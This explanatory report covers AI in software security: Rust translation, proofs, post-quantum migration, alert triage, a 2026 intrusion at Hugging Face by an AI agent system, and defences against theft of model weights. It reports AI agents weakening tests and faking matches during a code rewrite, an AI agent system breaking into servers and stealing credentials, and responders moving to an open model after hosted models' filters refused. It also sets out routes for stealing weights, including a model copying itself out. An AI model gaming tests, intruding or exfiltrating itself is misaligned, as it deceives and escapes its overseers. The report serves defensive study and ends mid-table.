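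The usual way to check a translated program is differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Google's security team did this with automatically generated inputs when it used AI to replace giflib, an image library, with a Rust version. The new library ran as fast as the old one, though the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). The comparison has to leave out inputs that trigger a memory error in the C program, because C's rules allow any result for those inputs and there is no correct output to compare against.

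Published success rates for AI translation of C to Rust are too high. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 AI translators and retested the 11 whose code was available and runnable. All 11 had faulty translations among their released outputs. The retests found 160 defects, 93 of them plain errors on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases had never tried an input that would reveal the fault.

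Anthropic ran into the same problem when it moved the API customers use to reach its models from Python to Rust. Python is already memory-safe, so the aim was speed, but checking the new code was just as hard. Claude wrote the first version of the core code in a week. By April 2026 that version passed about 98 per cent of its tests but matched the old system on only about a quarter of real requests, according to *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude had also weakened more than 100 of the tests while converting them. Anthropic's engineers then sent live requests to both systems, compared the results at each stage and reviewed every fix the agents made. A developer rejected one agent's attempt to force a match by pasting the missing text into the program's files. Public traffic moved to the Rust version in September.

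AI can supply some of the missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Anthropic's Mythos write tests for 68 small C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 a library. On average, the tests exercised 88 per cent of the branches (the points where a program chooses between paths). The translation tool did as well with these tests as with tests written by experts. Of 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 into code that passed every expert-written test, and GPT-5.4 did so for 70.

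Translation is harder with longer programs. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. A person had to step in briefly 1 to 11 times per program, and all six then passed the tests supplied with them. Given Hassnain's results, passing all the supplied tests is little more than a reason to start differential testing.

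### The Great Refactor and TRACTOR

*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the US think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a non-profit with a limited lifespan that would translate 100 million lines of code from the open-source libraries on which other software depends into Rust before 2030. This would cost about $100 million, or $1 a line. The Intel trial suggests that model fees would be only a few cents a line. IFP expects about 70 per cent of the money to go on expert staff, who would choose the libraries, build tools for checking equivalence, review the output and help existing maintainers switch.

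IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of flaws, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000 and that 70 per cent of flaws are memory errors. On these assumptions, each flaw costs $27,000 on average, so savings of $2 billion imply about 106,000 flaws in the 100 million lines, or one per thousand lines. Nearly nine-tenths of the saving depends on the exploitation rate. If attackers exploited one flaw in 2,000 instead of one in 200, the saving would fall to about $400 million, still four times the project's cost.

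Getting people to use the new libraries is the harder part. IFP acknowledges that many maintainers don't know Rust and that operators of critical infrastructure often keep outdated software running. Volunteers already behind on bug reports would have to learn an entire new program. IFP also expects attackers to move to flaws other than memory errors, and cites the 2021 Log4j vulnerability in a volunteer-run Java library as an example. The project had not yet secured its $100 million when daily.dev summarised an IEEE Spectrum article about it.

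DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) supports research into translating C code to Rust. Its goal, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, is to produce Rust of the quality and style that a skilled developer would write. Six teams, including Intel, started work in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates their results. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one award, of $5 million, went to researchers at four universities. In 2026, Wallach judged it too early to say which approach was winning.

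Wallach would start with parsers, the code that turns files and network messages into data a program can use. Parsers handle input from untrusted sources, and hand-written ones in C and C++ are arguably the source of 80 per cent of published vulnerabilities. The Heartbleed flaw was a parsing mistake in which the program did not check the length stated in an incoming message and sent back more memory than it should have.

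### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification covers every possible input, including those that no tester thought to try. An engineer first writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. For the file-transfer server, it might require that an upload never change anything outside the upload folder. A proof then shows, step by step, that the code satisfies the specification for every possible file name. A proof checker, a small program that applies only the rules of logic, confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. Anyone trying to verify the flawed server this way would have found the flaw, because the proof would have failed on the encoded characters that the server's filter missed.

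The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Researchers in Australia completed the first proof in 2009, showing that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires and so has no buffer overflows. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line of C. AI labs can have billions of lines of code, according to IFP's separate proposal for securing them. At seL4's rate, proving a billion lines would take more than two million person-years.

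AI could cut this cost by writing the proofs. An AI-written proof, unlike an AI-written patch, needs no human reader, because the checker tests every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, which uses some computing time. People still have to write the specification and read it carefully.

The libgit2 translation is an early example with real systems code. Rust's compiler works like a proof checker for a single property, memory safety, and 116,000 lines written by AI passed it with no more than four failures at any point. The same program then crashed on a basic command, because the compiler had checked only memory safety. Proving that a program does what it should takes far more reasoning, but models have improved quickly at that too. They recently solved mathematical problems that had been open for a century, according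 to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Interest in verification is growing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked verification ninth in importance among priorities for AI security, and AI that writes more secure code fifth. The paper discloses that one co-author's start-up could profit from the verification work it recommends. A natural first program for a lab to verify is a small one that controls whether data can leave the servers holding the weights.

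A proof covers only what its specification states. If the specification did not mention customers, the engineering firm could prove that uploads stay in their folder and still let one customer overwrite another's drawings. Hassnain also warns researchers to make sure that an automatic verifier reaches the statement it is meant to check, since otherwise it can report success without checking anything. Given the weakened tests at Anthropic, letting the same AI model write both the specification and the proof would be unwise.

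The 2009 proof of seL4 also assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, but it still assumes that the hardware works correctly. Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that became public in 2018, read secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform certain operations, and Wallach notes that safe Rust does not stop them either.

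Other attacks need no software flaw. The intruder who took over a company's cloud systems with one stolen developer token could have done so even if every program there had been proved correct. A proof would not have removed the file-transfer server's forgotten access to the drawings archive, because that access was a setting and the server was using it as designed.

### Replacing encryption

An engineer can prove that a program carries out an encryption method exactly, but this does not prove that the method is secure. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that is widely believed, but not proved, to be hard. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. Methods of this type let two computers agree on a secret key and let a device check that an update came from its maker. A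 large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so the US standards body NIST has approved replacements based on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography.

In late 2026 AI gave operators a second reason to switch. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for quick upgrades. The same day the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

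On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching individual programs would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected methods and are keeping their techniques secret. They also plan to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

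Some of the public confusion came from an unrelated discovery. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Specialists judged that it fell far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, and the NSA left both standards unchanged. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly.

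The NSA asks operators to first list everywhere their systems use cryptography, including the methods devices use to check updates. New purchases should meet the agency's list of approved algorithms. Operators should also plan to replace hardware that can't switch algorithms, and make sure the rest has enough memory and processing power to take new ones later. This last request, called cryptographic agility, is a precaution in case the new algorithms have weaknesses too. The guidance tells operators to remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. It suggests RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

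| Who | What | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US national security systems | New purchases meet the NSA's list | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Large UK organisations | Have a plan | 2028 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Key agreement | 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Digital signatures | 2031 |
| US agencies and large UK organisations | Finish | 2035 |

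An operator may depend on dozens of suppliers, and a new cryptographic method works only if both ends of a connection support it. An AI security agent could speed up the inventory by searching code, settings and network traffic for old methods. It can do much less about equipment already in the field. A controller checks the maker's signature before it accepts an update to its firmware, the built-in software that starts it. The part that does the checking is often in hardware that can't be altered, to prevent tampering. If the signature method fails, the update meant to fix it has to go through the same failed check. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

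Waiting also has a cost that operators can't see. The NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read once they can. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb gives the condition under which a secret is at risk:

years it must stay secret + years the switch will take > years until someone can break the encryption

If the switch takes five years, the old encryption must hold for 25 years to protect drawings of a pumping station that stay useful for 20, and for seven years to protect model weights that newer models overtake within two. The discoveries themselves are now worth stealing from AI labs, as are the weights of the models that made them. The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News.

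## Detecting and responding to intrusions

Patches and proofs do not stop an attacker who has a stolen password, so a defender also has to notice intruders, work out what they have reached and shut them out. Large organisations give this job to a security operations centre, a team that monitors what computers and users are doing.

### What a security team watches

The team works mainly from four kinds of records. Login records show who signed in, when and from where. Network flow records show which machines exchanged data and how much. Process records list the programs each computer started, and data movement records show who opened, copied or sent which files.

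Software compares activity records with rules or past behaviour and raises an alert when something looks wrong. In *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents that triage alerts, one such sign is two logins from places more than 500 miles apart, with too little time between them to make the trip. Someone may have stolen the password, or an employee's connection may run through an office abroad.

An analyst has to find out whether each alert is real. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe how this works at a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. The analyst checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, looks up which device had that machine's network address at the time, and then finds the device's owner. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser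 tab to the next, and a small fraction of the time deciding whether the alert is real.

Some alerts are accurate but need no response, such as one about a failed password-guessing attempt. Yang, Chen and colleagues draw this distinction in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, which reports measurements from a working security operations centre. The security vendor Rapid7 reports that 73 per cent of organisations in a 2025 survey by the training institute SANS named false positives, or alerts about harmless activity, as their top detection problem. A real warning can get lost among them. The US retailer Target suffered a large breach in 2013 although its security products had raised alerts.

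### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones even when the detector is very good. In an illustrative example, a company records 10 million events a day, 10 of them hostile. Its detector catches 99 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. An AI agent then triages the alerts, dismissing 99 per cent of the false ones and keeping 95 per cent of the true ones.

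| Illustrative day | Hostile | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Alerts from the detector | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| Alerts left after AI triage | about 9 | about 100 |

One in a thousand of the detector's alerts is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than 200 analysts a full shift. AI triage cuts the number to about 109, of which roughly one in twelve is real, and two or three analysts can review those in a shift.

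Catching more hostile events would hardly change the analysts' workload. If the detector caught every one, analysts would see one more true alert every ten days, whereas halving its false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 alerts a day. However, the company now misses about four hostile events a week, most of them because of AI triage.

The example also assumes a better agent than researchers have measured. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident-response agents on cloud alerts, the agent recognised 97.1 per cent of true attacks, missing 14 of 475. But it dismissed only 73 per cent of the 319 harmless alerts and treated the other 85 as real. At those rates, analysts in the example would face about 2,700 alerts a day, enough work for more than 50 people, though real harmless alerts may be easier to dismiss than those in the test. Experienced human analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of true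 attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms, according to the paper, but those ranges come from general operational data, not from the same cases.

Counting events one at a time also misses that an intruder usually causes several, which is the defender's best clue. An agent that links weak signals, as the imaginary engineering firm's agent did with three minor alerts, can find an attack that no single alert would reveal, provided it links them soon enough.

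### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to detect and respond to an intrusion in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent system uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run the intruder's code. The agent system then collected credentials and used them to move through several internal clusters (groups of servers that work together).

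Investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, 44 per cent of them on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In less than three hours that evening, the intruder took full control of one server (by 19:53 UTC), joined the company's internal network (at 21:23) and used a stolen credential (at 22:43) that, because of an old configuration mistake, gave it administrator rights over several clusters.

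Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI triage detected a break-in at the company. A language model reads the company's security records and separates real signals from daily noise. The link between several of these signals exposed the break-in, but only late. The company's follow-up report, as noze summarises it, acknowledges that several security tools had produced signals while the attack was under way. The system did not raise their severity as it should have, so nobody saw the attack as a whole. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem, adds in a post for SANS that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation to a more senior person.

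The security team cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting to page someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

To find out what the intruder had touched, the team then ran AI agents over the full log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved, extracted traces that would identify the same intruder elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. On a panel recorded in SANS's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Lee said about a day instead of three or four. Nobody did the same job by hand for comparison, so both figures are estimates.

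The intruder had cut up, scrambled and compressed the data it sent out, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The team found the rest after reproducing the scrambling key. If a team misses a stolen secret, the intruder might still be able to use it.

### When hosted models refused

Hugging Face had first tried frontier models that run on their developers' servers. The investigation required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and their filters treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

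The Hugging Face team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The team ran it on the company's own machines, where no provider could refuse the work and the attack data and stolen credentials stayed in-house. Hugging Face describes its investigation in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

The refusals quickly became a political issue. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that the filters had "actually impaired defensive security" and that the country only became less competitive by limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that these models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The company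 was more cautious in its own disclosure. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

That advice is sound whichever side of the argument is right. A file of attack commands looks the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it, so a filter that reads only the request will sometimes refuse an investigator. Providers can reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance, and Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme for this. Lee argues that such an exception process is not a fallback, and that organisations need a tested model instead. Access to that model also depends on policy. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

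### Cleaning up under doubt

Hugging Face replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. The rebuild took longer than expected because the intruder had scattered harmless test code around the network that closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence. Wherever responders couldn't tell the two apart, they rebuilt the machine. The only confirmed loss was five datasets containing solutions to two hacking tests. The company found no changes to the models, datasets or software packages it offers the public.

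The reconstruction showed what the intruder had done but not who was behind it. Delangue at first believed the company had caught the attack before the humans who started it became involved. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as its own models under test. According to iTnews, OpenAI had failed to notice their activity for a week.

This intruder was easier to catch than a careful one would be. Nobody had told it to avoid detection, and it repeated actions that had already succeeded, filled logs with incoherent text and left encryption keys behind. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists such habits as signs of an AI-driven attack, but later models may not have them, and an experienced human operator could suppress them.

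Lee recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers that no employee has any reason to use. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem. In the illustrative company, 10 million harmless events produce 10,000 false alerts because each has a small chance of looking suspicious. Almost no harmless event involves a decoy password, so almost any use of one deserves immediate attention. An AI intruder that tries every credential it finds is especially likely to trigger an alert.

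### How much time analysts save

Estimates of time saved are hard to compare. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, points out that industry figures vary widely and mostly measure elapsed time. If an alert that used to wait two hours in a queue now closes in ten minutes, the analyst has not saved nearly two hours of work. Hugging Face's estimate of hours instead of days has the same limitation, though elapsed time matters a great deal during an attack.

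Some of the best independent evidence comes from Banstola and colleagues, who built an agent and put it into daily use. The agent did the routine lookups and drafted a report, and a human closed the case. Its three heaviest users, who handled 100 of the 108 cases studied, saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time. That estimate relies on the analysts' recollection of how long manual work took. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, so the saving on a random alert could be smaller.

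Analysts rarely used the agent until they could check its findings quickly. At first it reported the results of its lookups as text. The results were correct, but one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the text-only model could not have invented. Analysts used the agent on three cases in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the two months after.

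The agent also ran on a small model, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash, on a single compact computer inside the university. A modest organisation can therefore run its own triage agent. It is unclear whether a model that small could have decoded the Hugging Face intruder's traffic, because the much larger GLM-5.2 did that work.

Microsoft reports bigger gains for its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an AI had set it.

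Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as it did on the 93 emails collected for the trial, and that analysts never look at emails it has cleared. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail, the gain fell to 3.1 times. About four-fifths of the gain came from hiding the cleared emails, and the rest from the agent's explanations. The vendor was testing its own product. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, raises the same weakness about a Microsoft trial of Security Copilot.

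### Missed attacks and over-reliance

Bono's trial also produced the clearest measurement of over-reliance. The agent had made no errors on the real emails, so Bono planted errors by labelling some phishing emails harmless and giving a plausible reason. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46 per cent of those phishing emails, even though they knew that about 5 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. Unaided analysts missed 17 per cent.

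The same analysts were more careful when the agent flagged an email as malicious. When it did so wrongly, 54 per cent agreed, but 48 per cent of unaided analysts made the same mistake, and the difference could be due to chance. The analysts using the agent also spent about 50 per cent longer on malicious emails than unaided analysts did.

Bono concludes that analysts need not see the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. This saves time, but nobody then catches the agent's misses. If the agent finds 80 per cent of phishing emails, as Bono assumes for the harder case, analysts who see only what it flags catch about 70 per cent of the total. Unaided analysts caught 79 per cent, though the trial was too small to rule out chance. A low-effort safeguard would be to give analysts a random sample of cleared emails without the verdicts, because they caught 83 per cent of the planted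 errors when they saw no verdict.

Other studies suggest that the way analysts use an AI tool matters as much as its accuracy. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people judging network alerts were right 65.4 per cent of the time unaided and 86.5 per cent after one round of AI guidance. When they could go back and forth with the tool, their accuracy returned to 65.4 per cent. Participants always did the back-and-forth condition last, which may explain some of the drop. The survey of alert screening also describes a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. They mostly asked it to explain commands and help with writing, and kept the high-stakes decisions for themselves.

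At the university, analysts did something similar with a much more capable agent. They reused at least part of its text in 91 per cent of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert about a tool that lets outsiders reach a program on a private computer. That would be worrying on a company server, but students do it all the time. The analysts knew this, and the agent could not have found it out with the tools it had. Analysts can add such local knowledge to the agent's instructions, and several rewrote theirs.

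Their corrections are weak evidence about the agent's accuracy because they had read its reasoning before making up their own minds. Given Bono's results, they could have missed a wrong "harmless" verdict.

### Letting an agent shut things down

An agent that can disable accounts or disconnect servers can stop an intruder while people are asleep, but it can also cause an outage over a false alarm. Defenders still want such agents because people may respond too slowly. In the Saturday night intrusion at Hugging Face, the intruder could have gone from one server to several clusters by the time someone had woken up, logged in and read the evidence.

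The choice depends on how often the alert is right and what each kind of mistake costs. Acting automatically is worthwhile when:

chance the alert is real × damage prevented > chance it is false × cost of a wrong shutdown

In the illustrative company, about 9 of every 109 alerts that remain after AI triage are real, so shutting systems down in response is worthwhile only if stopping a real intrusion prevents about eleven times as much damage as a mistaken shutdown causes. At the accuracy measured in *SIR-Bench*, far more false alerts remain, and the ratio has to be nearly 280.

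A lab may accept even 280 for a server that holds model weights, but not if the server also serves customers and the agent shuts it down hundreds of times a day. A wrong shutdown does more harm at a water plant, so a person who knows the process should normally decide whether to shut equipment down.

Whether an agent should act by itself also depends on the size of the action. It can cancel a login session on weak evidence, because a mistake would take only a minute of an innocent employee's time. But small steps may not be enough. The Hugging Face intruder had software on eleven servers that restarted when stopped, so isolating one server would have left the software running on the others. An alert team needs the authority to cut off a whole section of the network, and it needs to decide in advance who holds that authority overnight. The post-mortem recommends this arrangement for an organisation's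 own AI agents, which can themselves become a danger, and the same arrangement suits servers and accounts.

Before giving an agent the power to act, a team can learn how it would behave by recording what it proposes and what people then do. At the university, for example, the agent called 38 of the 108 alerts harmless. Analysts removed its proposed action on 34 of the other 70, in two cases only because someone had already taken that action. They never chose a stronger action than the agent had proposed. If the agent had been able to act by itself, it would have blocked someone or something in up to 32 cases where the analysts saw no need.

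## How model weights could be stolen and how well they are protected

Hugging Face could recover from its July intrusion, but a lab cannot take back stolen model weights. The thief can run them without the developer's safeguards, and defenders lose any head start they had from using the model first.

Model weights are becoming more valuable to steal. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that the most valuable models will be those that carry out AI research themselves, and that labs will gain more from using such models internally than from selling access to them. A thief could use a stolen model of this kind to help build its successor.

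### Theft and imitation

Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, is a different problem from weight theft. The new model is usually much weaker than the original. The developer can also slow, block or alter the exchange, because every question goes to its own servers.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves measurably at high-risk skills such as coding, hacking or biology. To prevent distillation, Anthropic has a small model shorten and rewrite much of the working text that its newest public model, Fable 5, produces between steps. When Anthropic trained models on transcripts altered this way, the gains in coding and hacking dropped clearly,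 but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it.

None of this helps against someone who has the weights. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it gets better at preventing distillation, since stricter customer checks and rewritten answers make it harder to get at a model's abilities in any other way. There is already interest in copying its best models. The only misuse case involving the Fable or Mythos models in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) was one of distillation.

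An April 2026 incident shows why it matters where the weights are. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available at the time, for about two weeks. Anthropic was able to contain the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors had only sent requests to the model and never reached the weights.

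### Thirty-eight ways in

The labs' security ratings are based on a scale from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. It generally included a method only if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. It made exceptions for some new AI-specific methods that most experts thought likely to work, and for a few advanced ones that several experts vouched for but could not document publicly.

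| Group | Routes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the lab has not patched |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the login system | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a security product |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Planting malicious code in machine-learning tools |
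| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device, or an armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromising equipment the lab buys |
| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion or placing a spy in a job |

AI agents that find and patch flaws can help defend against the first group and parts of several others, but not against bribery. RAND's main conclusion is that strong defenses against one group do not make up for weak defenses against another, since each can be a separate path to the weights. Some of these paths are also cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, and the break-in at the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's personal computer that had not been updated, though a patch had been available for more than two years.

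RAND then asked the experts to score from 1 to 5 how likely attackers of different strengths were to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for anyone weaker than a leading state hacking group, so a lab that plans only for criminals could leave all eight undefended.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed most where the stakes are highest, about physical break-ins, suppliers, spies and the capabilities of states. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, partly because the experts could not score methods that are still secret.

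### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities, and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | not specified |
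| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. US spy agencies alone carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents cited by RAND. SL5 is meant for the handful of targets to which a state assigns its best people. Thiergart and colleagues envision such an attack as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public.

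SL3 works mainly by reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. The lab keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines used for nothing else. Staff who need to use the weights go through software that lets them run the model but makes it hard to copy, and several people must approve sensitive access. The lab also runs an insider-threat programme, plants decoys, and pays an elite outside team to attack it, giving the team access to its designs and code. The lab has to assume that an intruder already has an employee's password or a zero-day.

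At SL4 the lab no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. The lab also uses confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. Nearly all the experts agreed that confidential computing was the next big step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The lab's security team needs experience with foreign intelligence services and the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.

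SL5 requires that the weights be completely isolated from the outside world and that nobody go near them unsupervised. The lab writes its own software, builds its own hardware or buys it from an extremely reliable supplier, and mathematically verifies key hardware components. The model takes the same time over every answer so that attackers can't learn anything from response times. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could reach this level yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. It exempted copies that serve customers from the isolation requirement because it knew of no way to isolate them.

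The interviewed experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined superpower. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen. RAND presents its lists of measures as a rough guide and includes no formal test, so two competent assessors could place the same lab at different levels.

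### Work that has to start years ahead

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft thanks the heads of security at OpenAI and Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

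The first version, from March 2026, contains 43 controls. Each adds guidance for AI labs to an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls. They cover only measures that take years to prepare. Most of the usual controls for high-security government systems would also apply, and the task force plans to map those later.

In the design, a lab puts its research, training and internal use of the model on a network with no connection to the outside. Smaller isolated areas within that network, called weight enclaves, hold the weights and the few machines that need to read them. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. An AI model that does research can still write and run its own experiments, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that even if every other defence failed and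 nobody noticed, a thief would need too long to get the weights out for the theft to be useful.

Three kinds of preparation are slow:

- **Chips.** The processors that run the model have to keep their memory private from the computer they sit in, encrypt traffic between chips and resist physical tampering. The manufacturer must design these features in before it finalises the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and Nvidia's security claims do not cover physical attacks.
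- **Buildings.** The draft borrows US intelligence standards for secure rooms. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals, windows are banned unless a safety code requires one, and nothing inside is wireless.
- **People.** Staff fall into five grades of sensitivity. Only the top grade may enter the secure areas without an escort, and never alone. Vetting for that grade includes interviews with the employee and their references.

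A company cannot check government records as a security service can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the attackers they have in mind. They also leave open whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings. Training runs spread over several sites may also be impossible, because enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other over a network and would have to exchange data on encrypted drives.

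The biggest drawback is that a lab cannot sell access to its strongest model and also protect it to this standard, because a network with no outside connections cannot serve the public. The draft suits a lab that keeps its best model for its own research and sells weaker ones, which is a lot to assume of companies that compete for customers.

The draft also treats the model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out. The same isolation and caps would help against this threat, but the task force has left measures specific to it for a later version.

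### Why the size of the file matters

The time a thief needs to copy the weights out depends on three quantities:

t = S / (c × b)

The time it takes to steal a weight file depends on its size, how much the thief can compress it, and how fast data can leave. One terabyte leaving at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. An egress limit that caps outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second stretches that to about 116 days. If the thief can compress the file 16-fold, the theft would take about a week under the same cap.

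A long transfer helps only if someone might notice it. If the defender has the same chance p of spotting the thief each day, the thief finishes unseen with probability (1 − p)^t, with t in days. For the three cases above, the defender's chance of catching the theft in time is:

| Chance of noticing per day | 28 hours | 116 days | 7 days |
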